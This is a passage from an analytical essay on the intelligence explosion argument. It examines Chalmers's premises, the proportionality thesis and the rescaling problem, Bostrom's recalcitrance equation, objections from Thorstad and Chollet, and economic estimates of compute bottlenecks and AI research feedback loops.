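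Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objects that the argument "proves both too much and too little". He argues that if the reasoning were right, the singularity would already exist. According to Chalmers, Prinz relies on Bostrom's simulation argument. Superintelligent beings would create so many simulated people that we are probably simulated ourselves, and our creators would probably destroy us before we built an AI++ that could threaten them. Chalmers replies that such beings would probably run millions of simulations at once without watching them, and an unwatched simulation would pose little danger to its creators. But even if Prinz is right about the creators, he has only described a very likely defeater, and all three premises could still be true.

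### Reaching the human level and passing it

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly with an argument from brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would behave enough like a brain to count as AI. Some critics, including Penrose, hold that no ordinary computer could do what a brain does. Chalmers gives them the same answer as Bringsjord, that engineers might build a machine that uses whatever physical processes the brain relies on. To reject this reply, a critic must claim that something nonphysical affects the brain and that nobody could copy it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the question settled.

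Three of Chalmers's commentators thought AI would leave out something essential to intelligence, namely understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers replies that engineers could give an emulated brain a robot body, or simulate its surroundings too. He guesses that people will be able to simulate brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allows a second century for whatever else matters inside the brain and a third for the body and its environment. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

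To support the extension premise, Chalmers defines an extendible method as one that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent systems. He argues that if people create AI, they will use an extendible method, so they will soon be able to extend it and create AI+. He notes that biological reproduction, the usual way of creating human-level intelligence, isn't obviously extendible.

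Brain emulation has the same limitation. A perfect emulation of an average person has average intelligence, and making the copy more faithful won't raise it above the original. This is a problem for Chalmers, because the method he relies on to reach the human level may not go any further. He answers that emulations could help researchers find an extendible method. Emulations could run on faster hardware or work in large groups, and researchers could study them or alter them to make them more intelligent. This is plausible, but it means the first emulation might come long before anyone knows how to build something better.

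Chalmers thinks that direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably all extendible, though he doubts that programming an AI from scratch will succeed. With machine learning, for example, people could improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading AI systems are built with machine learning, so if one of them reached the human level, this argument would apply to it directly.

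Chalmers claims that the rest of the extension argument follows from the definition of "extendible", but this inference has a small gap. A method that has produced a machine of average human intelligence is extendible if it can easily produce a slightly better one. AI+ has to surpass the most intelligent human, and the improvements could run out before reaching that level. How much this matters depends on how widely human intelligence varies. The human range looks narrow compared with the distance between humans and mice, and Good thought that matching a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than matching an ordinary baby.

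Chalmers finds two other possible objections implausible: that humans are at a peak of intelligence with no easy path upward, and that people can create intelligence only up to their own level. It would be an odd coincidence if our ability to build minds ended exactly at our own level of intelligence.

### The induction on successive machines

The amplification premise is the one that turns a machine slightly better than people into a superintelligence. Chalmers calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and writes δ (delta) for the difference in intelligence between them. Each later machine belongs to the series only if the previous machine created it and it is more intelligent than its creator by at least δ. The argument is then:

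1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every *n* greater than 0, if AIₙ exists, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every *n*, there will be AI++.
4. So if there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++.

Step 2 depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose AI₀ has an intelligence of 100 and creates AI₁, which has 110. According to the thesis, AI₁ can create something at least ten points better than anything AI₀ could create. Since AI₀ could create a machine with 110, AI₁ can create one with 120, that machine can create one with 130, and so on.

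Steps of size δ must eventually add up to superintelligence on an ordinary numerical scale, provided that superintelligence is a finite distance away. But someone who uses Alexander's scale of ordinals might accept every step and still deny that the steps reach superintelligence, because repeatedly adding 1 to a finite number never reaches ω. Chalmers avoids the problem by allowing δ to be a ratio and setting AI++ at a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times.

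Chalmers also needs the thesis to hold for only one type of machine that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

### Who designed the first machine

Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design something even better. Chalmers adds that such a machine can surpass itself "if it is itself designed by humans", a condition that Good left out. Because it designs better than any human, it can design something more intelligent than any machine a human could design, including itself.

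This reasoning works if one clever person designed the machine unaided, but large teams design AI systems with the help of computers, test results and other AI programs. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, reports that AI systems have already found better methods for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices and helped write the code for new AI systems.

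Suppose the best engineer working alone could design a machine that scores 80 on some test, while a company with all its tools could design one that scores 120. The company builds that machine, and the machine alone can design one that scores 100. It is a better designer than any individual human, but it can't design its own equal.

The same problem arises in the induction. Chalmers allows AI₀ to be human or artificial, but he treats it as a single system with a single level of intelligence. If AI₀ is a company, the first AI+ could be more intelligent than every employee but less intelligent than the company as a whole, so δ would be negative and the series would never start. Chalmers says that AI₁ can be any AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator, at least where there is no sharp boundary between AI+ and lesser systems. But if AI₁ has to exceed its creator, it's no longer true by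 definition that there is an AI₁ whenever there is AI+.

The best way to repair the argument is to suppose that the machine can be copied. If it is better than each engineer at that engineer's job, the company could replace its staff with copies that use the same tools, and should then design better machines than before. This requires enough computers to run all the copies, and the copies would have to coordinate at least as well as people do. It also requires more of the machine than Good's argument did, because being the best at thinking up designs isn't enough if people are still better at running the experiments.

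Better AI tools may bring the first AI+ sooner, but they also make the human team stronger, so the new machine has to be better to improve on the team's work. Chalmers notes, however, that the process could in principle start below the human level, with a machine that is less intelligent overall but good at improving itself. His theoretical example is Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is useful. In 2012, Chalmers was unconvinced by Schmidhuber's claim that such machines were well on the way to an intelligence explosion, because their implementation lagged so far behind the theory.

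### What the proportionality thesis decides

Chalmers stated the thesis in two ways. In 2010, he wrote of proportionate increases, which suggests percentages. In 2012, he wrote that an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems designed, which suggests a fixed number of points. The table compares these versions with two series in which the thesis fails. Every series starts at 100 points, and the first machine gains 10.

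| Gain in each generation | Score after 10 generations | Score after 49 generations | Generations needed to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent every time | 259 | 10,672 | 49 |
| 10 points every time | 200 | 590 | 990 |
| 10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent, 2.5 percent and so on (10 percent divided by the generation number) | 133 | 155 | about 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on (half the previous gain) | 121 | 121 | never |

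Every machine in the table is more intelligent than its maker. If each generation improves on the last by 10 percent, the machines pass 100 times the starting level in 49 generations. If the percentage gain halves each generation, they never get more than about 21 percent above the starting level. If the gain is 10 percent divided by the generation number, there is no upper limit, but reaching 100 times the starting level takes about 60 billion billion generations. So someone can reject the intelligence explosion without believing that intelligence has a maximum.

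The two versions of the thesis also imply very different timescales. At one generation a year, percentage gains would reach the target within decades, as "soon after" requires, but fixed gains would take almost a thousand years. To support the claim about time, Chalmers also assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than human brains. Even steady percentage growth can be slow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) calculates that a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2 percent a year.

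The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the argument is unsound, because a series of exponentially shrinking gains approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definitions, which require every machine in the series to exceed its maker by at least δ. This answers the objection to the argument's logic, but it leaves step 2 in doubt, which says that each machine in the series will be followed by another. If gains shrink as McDermott supposed, step 2 is false, because they will eventually fall below δ and the series will end.

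McDermott also argued that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers accepts that a single method is unlikely to lead all the way to AI++, but he uses extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, which needs only a small extension. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to invent better methods. He distinguishes hill-climbing, or improving a design by small steps, from "hill-leaping", in which the designer jumps straight to a promising design it sees some distance away. Hill-leaping might free a designer who is stuck because every small change makes the design worse. This makes an early halt less likely but leaves the size of the later gains unknown.

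Chalmers argues for the thesis only briefly. He expects a 10 percent increase in the relevant abilities to lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by much more than 10 percent. As evidence, he calls the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human would have designed nothing important.

Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. A single early case can't show that the thesis would keep holding through a long series of self-improvements, which is the claim he denies. He doesn't deny that it held at some moments in the history of AI. He adds that Chalmers switches between intelligence and the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than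 he was, but they couldn't have designed what he did. It also isn't obvious that Turing's advantage as a designer was small.

Thorstad's most damaging point is that Turing's computers, though remarkable, may have had no design ability at all. An explosion requires better designers to produce systems that are also better designers, so the example provides very little evidence about the thesis, even at that one moment.

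### The rescaling problem

The numbers in the table depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose a second researcher measures the machines that gain 10 percent per generation, but uses the base-10 logarithm of the original score. The starting score of 100 becomes 2, and 10,000 becomes 4. On this scale, the same machines take 49 generations to double their intelligence, and their gain per generation falls from about 2 percent to about 1 percent, so the explosion on the original scale appears as slow growth with diminishing returns.

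Both scales put the machines in the same order, so we can't use a ranking to determine which scale is right. Dominance lets us rank some minds above others without choosing weights for their abilities, but the proportionality thesis is about how much more intelligent one machine is than another, which dominance can't establish.

Pigliucci encountered part of this problem when, according to the IEET account, Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in his talk. Chalmers defines all three in the published article, which answers Pigliucci's complaint as stated. But his definition of AI++ refers to the distance between a mouse and the most intelligent human, which depends on the scale. Equal distances are equal numbers of points on the example's original scale but equal ratios on the logarithmic scale.

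Chess has a similar ambiguity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. If a program gains 100 Elo points with each new version, its rating rises linearly, while its odds against a fixed opponent improve by about 78 percent each time. Both descriptions are correct, so it is unclear whether the program is improving linearly or exponentially.

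Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument succeeds on one measure, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure on which it fails. He therefore considers only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence. This excludes, for example, a scale that gives all machines above the human level nearly the same score. But it's much less clear that intuition favors points over ratios. People readily judge that a human is far more intelligent than a mouse, but they have no obvious way to judge whether one large difference is ten times another.

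Some conclusions still hold when the scale changes. If intelligence grows without limit, so does its logarithm, and if one becomes infinite at a certain date, so does the other. But this isn't true of a measure with a maximum, as Hutter's chess example showed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives an engineering example: if the average time between a system's mistakes became infinite, its share of correct answers would reach 100 percent.

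Chalmers's conclusion is about a large but finite gain in intelligence, so it doesn't hold on every scale for measuring intelligence. A defender could restate it in units that don't depend on such a scale. "These machines will do a century of medical research in a year" is a clear prediction whether anyone calls them twice or 100 times as intelligent as people.

### Replacing intelligence with two capacities

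Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't need a single property called intelligence. It uses a capacity G that amplifies itself, and a capacity H that people care about and that grows when G grows enough. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability. Chalmers deliberately leaves G unspecified, which Pigliucci complained about. The argument is a template, and anyone who uses it has to name a G and an H for which the premises are plausible.

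To make this precise, he assigns each system a positive number G, and defines G′ as the highest value of G that the system can give to something it creates. G is self-amplifying for people if they can create a system with a higher G than their own, and if any two systems *a* and *b* in the resulting line of descent satisfy

$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)} \quad \text{whenever } G(a) > G(b)$$

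Applied to programming ability, the proportionality thesis means that if *a* is 10 percent better at programming than *b*, the best programmer that *a* can create must be at least 10 percent better than the best that *b* can create.

Suppose people create AI₁, whose G is δ times their own. By the condition above, the best system AI₁ can create has at least δ times the G of the best system people can create. People can create AI₁, so AI₁ can create an AI₂ with at least δ times AI₁'s G. After *n* generations, G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. Reaching 100 times the human level takes log_δ 100 generations, which is 49 if δ is 1.1 and 463 if it is 1.01.

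The series with halving gains breaks the condition at the first step. People score 100 and can create a machine that scores at most 110, and that machine can create one that scores at most 115.5. The first machine is 10 percent more capable than people, but the best machine it can create is only 5 percent better than the best one people can create.

This version solves the problem of combining many abilities into one score. It doesn't solve the rescaling problem, because the condition compares ratios. Suppose one system has a G of 100 and another has 10,000, and each can create a successor with a G 10 percent higher. The larger value of G is 100 times the smaller, and the same is true of G′, so the condition holds. If we take base-10 logarithms, the values of G become 2 and 4, and the values of G′ become about 2.04 and 4.04. The ratio for G is then 2, but the ratio for G′ is slightly lower,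 so the condition fails.

The link between G and H can be much weaker. Chalmers requires only "loose tracking", meaning that H will reach any given level, however high, once G is high enough. If G grew by 10 percent each generation, and a thousandfold increase in G were enough to multiply H by 100, that would take 73 generations. But loose tracking also allows H to grow as the logarithm of G. If G started at 100 and H at 2, multiplying H by 100 would then take nearly 4,800 generations. Programming ability could grow explosively while H barely changed over any period that people would care about.

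The link therefore has to be strong enough for H to grow quickly, and it has to hold in machines. A correlation between programming and scientific reasoning in humans is weak evidence of this, since the two might not be correlated in a machine with a very different design. There is also a specific reason to expect the correlation to fail in machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks whose results a computer can check automatically, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. There is no quick test of whether a political decision was wise, as there often is of whether a program works.

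Chalmers leaves the strength of these correlations open, but he suggests that H could also grow indirectly. Better programmers might be no happier than others but still be better at creating happy systems. It would then be enough for G to correlate with the ability to create systems with H, provided the designers chose to create them. This makes an explosion in some valuable ability more likely, but a machine could also use the same skill to create systems that are good at waging war.

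### The superteacher

The 2012 reply covered 26 commentaries. Chalmers counted about fifteen as at least sympathetic to the singularity and about seven as thoroughly skeptical. Only three of the skeptics, McDermott, Bringsjord and Arkady Plotnitsky, engaged with his arguments in detail. He called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the 26 had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected the success of his arguments might depend largely on it.

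At one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley, a teacher came closer to the issue by suggesting that the reasoning might also apply to teaching. Chalmers turned this into a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is a teacher whom we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is itself teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

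People have trained teachers for thousands of years without setting off such an explosion, so something must be wrong with the parody. Chalmers suggests that ordinary training may never produce a superteacher. Even if it did, a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain would probably reduce the gains further. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't establish an explosion. Something about designing machines has to make it different from teaching.

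Teachers have to work with the brains their pupils already have, whereas an AI designer can give the next system more memory, faster hardware or a new way of learning. AI designers therefore don't face the most obvious limit on the superteacher. But it doesn't follow that a designer who is 10 percent better will produce a system that is 10 percent better at design, or that this would happen 49 times in a row.

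## Whether repeated self-improvement would speed up or fade

Whether Chalmers's proportionality thesis would hold for dozens of generations depends on how much harder AI research becomes as it advances and on how much research each better machine adds. Economists have recently begun trying to measure both.

### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a simple relation, which Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes as

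$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

*I* is a system's intelligence at time *t*, so the left-hand side is how fast that intelligence is rising. *O* is optimization power, the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. *R* is recalcitrance, the effort needed to raise intelligence by one more unit. Bostrom gives no units for any of the three.

The equation is close to a definition, and it can't be used to predict anything without specifying how effort (*O*) and recalcitrance (*R*) change as intelligence (*I*) rises. Suppose people supply some of the effort and the system supplies the rest, in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that recalcitrance might rise, because a system would find the easy improvements first. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth eventually becomes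 linear.

Bostrom assumed the opposite, that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises and equals 1/*I*. In his model, as Thorstad reports, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These times follow if human effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months and the system starts out contributing as much effort as the people do. The equation is then d*I*/d*t* = *aI*(1 + *I*), where *I* starts at 1 and *a* is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 18 months.

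### One exponent

If machines do all the research, a single exponent can stand for everything that speeds the process up or slows it down:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,I^{m}$$

Here *k* sets the initial pace and *m* determines how the pace responds to rising intelligence. The growth rate, meaning the percentage gain per year, is *kI*ᵐ⁻¹. It falls over time if *m* is below 1, stays constant if *m* is 1, and rises if *m* is above 1. With effort proportional to intelligence, constant recalcitrance gives *m* = 1, Benthall's rising recalcitrance gives *m* = 0, and Bostrom's falling recalcitrance gives *m* = 2. In the table, intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 50 percent a year.

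| *m* | Growth rate | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | falls | 2 years | 1,998 years |
| 0.5 | falls | 1.7 years | 122 years |
| 1 | constant | 1.4 years | 14 years |
| 1.5 | rises | 1.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 2 | rises | 1 year | just under 2 years |

The first doubling takes between one and two years in every row, so someone watching the early stages could easily mistake one kind of growth for another. In the rows where the growth rate falls, intelligence keeps growing, but a thousandfold gain might take so long that growth seems to have stopped. In the last two rows, intelligence becomes infinite after four years and two years respectively. No physical quantity does that, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

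Exponential growth at a constant rate may or may not count as an "explosion". The blog of Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 percent interest. Its balance grows exponentially, but the owner never experiences a wealth explosion. Thorstad notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

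### Why growth might fade

Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the predicted growth for five reasons. One is that a claim of sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth (the kind in the table's last two rows) needs extraordinary evidence. World population grew at least exponentially for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that it would be infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion. This is a good reason not to extend a curve just because it fits the past, though it doesn't show that machine intelligence would level off too.

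He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. He thinks replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

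His most relevant case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold, while the number of transistors rose about three-million-fold. Effort therefore doubled only about four times while the number of transistors doubled more than 21 times. If chips had been doing the research, a 14 percent increase in research effort from each doubling of transistors would have kept the pace constant, and a larger increase would have sped it up. So growth can accelerate even as ideas get much harder to find, provided that the product feeds back strongly enough into the research.

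Bottlenecks are another reason to doubt that self-improvement would keep speeding up. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the last tenth doesn't speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Thorstad thinks work such as mining materials and building factories would be hard to make thousands of times more efficient overnight. A tenfold speed-up in AI research would still be enormous, but it would be a single gain rather than runaway growth.

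Physical limits will also stop any growth eventually, but they matter to this argument only if they are close. Transistors are already only about ten atoms wide, chips overheat when too much energy goes through them, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect Moore's law to end, but weaker reasons to expect software progress to end, because software can improve on the same chips.

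The last of the five reasons is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The transistor comparison is persuasive, but the evidence from games is weaker than it looks, because a linear rise in Elo ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. One candidate now is the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, which the research group METR tracks.

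### Thorstad's answer to Bostrom

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that machine intelligence would be easy to improve. Engineers could simplify the first brain emulation so that it runs faster, let a machine read the whole Library of Congress, or give it better hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to expect them to be large or lasting enough to produce superintelligence. He points out that humanity already has the knowledge in the Library of Congress and has gained only limited benefit from it. Bostrom also suggested that one clever software insight might be all that is missing, but Thorstad thinks this restates the hope without arguing for it. Both criticisms seem fair.

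Bostrom arrived at a recalcitrance of 1/*I* by supposing that computers had been doubling in capacity every 18 months while the effort of improving them stayed roughly constant. Thorstad answers that effort rose 18-fold and that intelligence didn't keep up with hardware, so recalcitrance has been increasing.

Whether recalcitrance has risen depends on the unit. Effort per *doubling* of transistors rose 18-fold, but Bostrom's recalcitrance is effort per *unit*, and the last doubling added about 1.5 million times as many transistors as the first. Effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of roughly 80,000. Bostrom's assumption would be nearly right if we measured intelligence by the number of transistors, but if each doubling counted as one more unit of intelligence, recalcitrance would have risen, as Thorstad claims. The 18-fold figure therefore adds little to Thorstad's objection,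 which depends almost entirely on his point about slow growth in intelligence. The rescaling problem with Chalmers's thesis also affects Bostrom's equation.

### Minds and their situation

Chollet's essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) argued that a mind's abilities depend on its body, upbringing and culture, so nobody can raise them indefinitely by improving the brain alone. He argued that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language, and that people with extraordinary IQs don't gain extraordinary power over their circumstances. He thought civilization as a whole would build superhuman AI over a long period, and that no such AI could build a better one by itself, any more than one person could. Yudkowsky quoted the essay at length and answered it point by point in *A reply to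 Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Yudkowsky replies that Chollet's reasoning would also imply that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees, who depend on their surroundings too. He thinks differences between people are a poor guide to what is possible, since all human brains have nearly the same design. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, which started with no human games and in three days learned to play Go far better than any person. Human players had built their skill on centuries of shared experience. So a single system can sometimes overtake a civilization's accumulated skill, and Chollet would have to explain why designing AI is different.

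Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate as much reliable practice as it needs. Some parts of AI research are similar, such as making a program run faster, but nobody has an equally quick test of whether a new idea about learning will work at full scale.

Chollet also claimed that human brains have never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster but their laboratory equipment did not, progress would be perhaps 50 times faster. If their computers ran a thousand times faster instead, he guesses that progress might be only five times faster. Even if these numbers are wrong, it's hard to believe that faster researchers would make no difference.

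Chollet and Yudkowsky agree more about science than their tone suggests. Chollet wrote that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it had in the previous half-century, despite far greater resources. In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential* (AI Podcast Clips), he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real, but says that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. He regards the growing number of published papers as a measure of the resources science consumes, not of its progress. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent science has been linear and blames human bureaucracy. He objects to Chollet's more general claim that no complex real-world system compounds, and thinks world GDP is an obvious counterexample.

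Computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with parts of Chollet's essay but disagrees with it about science. He believes scientific progress has been accelerating because science produces better tools for doing science. For example, physicists use computer simulations, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, but adds that a large, fast simulated population of average humans would still speed up discovery.

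None of them has a unit of scientific progress, so it's hard to say who is right about the trend. Even if Chollet is right that progress by human scientists is linear, that is limited evidence about machines. Unlike a discovery in physics, which doesn't create more physicists, a discovery that halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher lets the same computers run twice as many.

### Intelligence and techne

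Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, turn Chollet's point about culture and tools into a prediction. They distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artifacts. Human intelligence has changed little over history, while human techne has improved enormously. Techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence does. They therefore argue that if machines overtake people in techne, the transition will probably be long, and human organizations could keep control.

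The distinction is useful, because what a machine can do in the world depends on techne. The inference about time is less secure, because the width of the range doesn't determine how fast a machine would cross it. Suppose the best-equipped people have a thousand times the techne of the worst-equipped, which is about ten doublings. A machine would cross that range in ten years if its techne doubled every year, but in ten months if it doubled every month. Machines may also start partway across, since people are already giving them software, libraries and access to the internet.

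### Experiments and data

Benthall tried to show that a machine can't get far by rewriting itself. He treats intelligence as skill at prediction, and points out that a perfectly accurate calculation can't become more accurate and that hardware limits its speed. A machine also has no intelligent way to improve its prior, the assumptions it makes before it sees data. To predict much better, it would need more data or better hardware, and both might get harder to find.

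All of this could be true of a machine already near those limits, but current methods don't seem to have been near them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Engineers achieved this partly by using experiments to learn which assumptions to build into a system, and a machine could do the same for its successors.

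Experiments take time, however. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models intelligence as skill at choosing which hypothesis to test. An agent with intelligence *β* picks the best hypothesis with probability *β* and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction *r* are useful. Its chance of success on each test is

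$$\beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

If one hypothesis in ten is useful, a perfect chooser always succeeds and an agent with a *β* of 0.1 succeeds 19 percent of the time, so the perfect chooser is about five times faster. As useful hypotheses get rarer, its advantage rises toward a limit of ten, the ratio of the two values of *β*. In Luuk's simulations, even the perfect chooser took about 95 times longer to finish when each test took 100 times longer.

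The cap on the advantage follows largely from his definition of intelligence. His agents can't invent a quicker test or learn more from the same result, though good scientists regularly do both. His point about waiting for results is stronger. He accepts that it applies less to purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, but its largest experiments occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months.

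### Whether thinking can replace computing

The dispute over compute bottlenecks is about those experiments. If AI systems took over the thinking in AI research but the number of chips stayed fixed, would progress accelerate? Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this equation:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *Ȧ* is the speed at which it improves. *K* is the computing power available for research, *L* is the amount of intellectual work, and *F* combines *K* and *L* into total research effort. The exponent *φ* (phi) describes how earlier progress affects later progress. The exponent *λ* (lambda) is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. *θ* (theta) is a constant. Once AI systems can replace researchers, better algorithms let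 the same chips run more of these systems, so *L* grows along with *A*.

Whether growth is explosive depends on whether thinking can substitute for computing. If it can, because more careful researchers need fewer experiments, growth is explosive when *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1. If thinking and computing are complements, so that each is of little use without the other, extra researchers soon have to wait for computing, and growth is explosive only if *φ* alone is greater than 1. For example, if *φ* is 0.4 and *λ* is 0.7, the sum is 1.1, so growth is explosive in the first case but not in the second. Whitfill and Wu consider a *φ* above 1 implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI. Earlier work by Ege Erdil and colleagues found it possible that the sum exceeds 1, though the evidence was mixed.

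To test whether computing can easily replace staff, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between the two from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so companies that could easily replace staff with computing should have shifted strongly towards it. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Their estimate was 2.58, which indicates that staff and computing are good substitutes.

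Researchers may need experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those experiments have become more expensive as models have grown. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make the two inputs perfect complements. The same 27 observations can therefore support either side of the dispute, depending on how researchers use small experiments to learn about large models.

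The data are also limited. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that OpenAI used an estimated 90 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. The two ratios may count different things. An error in the assumed ratio would not matter if it stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, either estimate could be badly wrong.

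### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, avoid having to choose a scale of intelligence. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of ability, and ask whether its growth would speed up with no increase in human researchers or chips. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration". It corresponds to an *m* above 1. Their condition is

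$$\text{(return to research)} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. The first ε measures how research effort (*R*) responds to the capabilities of AI systems (*C*), and the second measures how those capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency (*A*).

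Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. To keep progress at the same pace, research effort must triple each time efficiency triples. A tripling of efficiency raises AI systems by about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. If each point made research about 15 percent more productive, seven points would roughly triple the effective effort, and progress would sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has added only about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points less than double the effective effort, and progress would slow if people stopped adding researchers and chips. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for progress to keep accelerating by itself, but that it seems to be getting stronger.

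This is the best available attempt to quantify Good's inference, but it could easily be wrong about whether the threshold has been reached. The estimate that efficiency triples each year covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of a tenfold yearly gain for the whole process. If that were right and effort still tripled, the threshold would fall from 15 percent to about 7, and the present 9 percent would exceed it. But if research effort is growing faster than they assume, returns would be lower and the threshold higher. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months.

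The 9 percent also comes from self-reported productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview reports a roughly fourfold gain. A 2026 report co-written by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, describes an eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code each engineer adds per day. Nobody outside the companies has verified their figures, and research output may have grown far less than the amount of code. On tests of AI research skills, the companies report that recent models beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but usually fail at complicated debugging.

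Clark himself expects much more. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Import AI, he writes that he has reluctantly come to believe that AI research will soon be automated from end to end. That would remove the human bottleneck, but it wouldn't guarantee acceleration, because research could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough or if experiments have to wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues think Good overlooked this when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

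### Spurts and partial explosions

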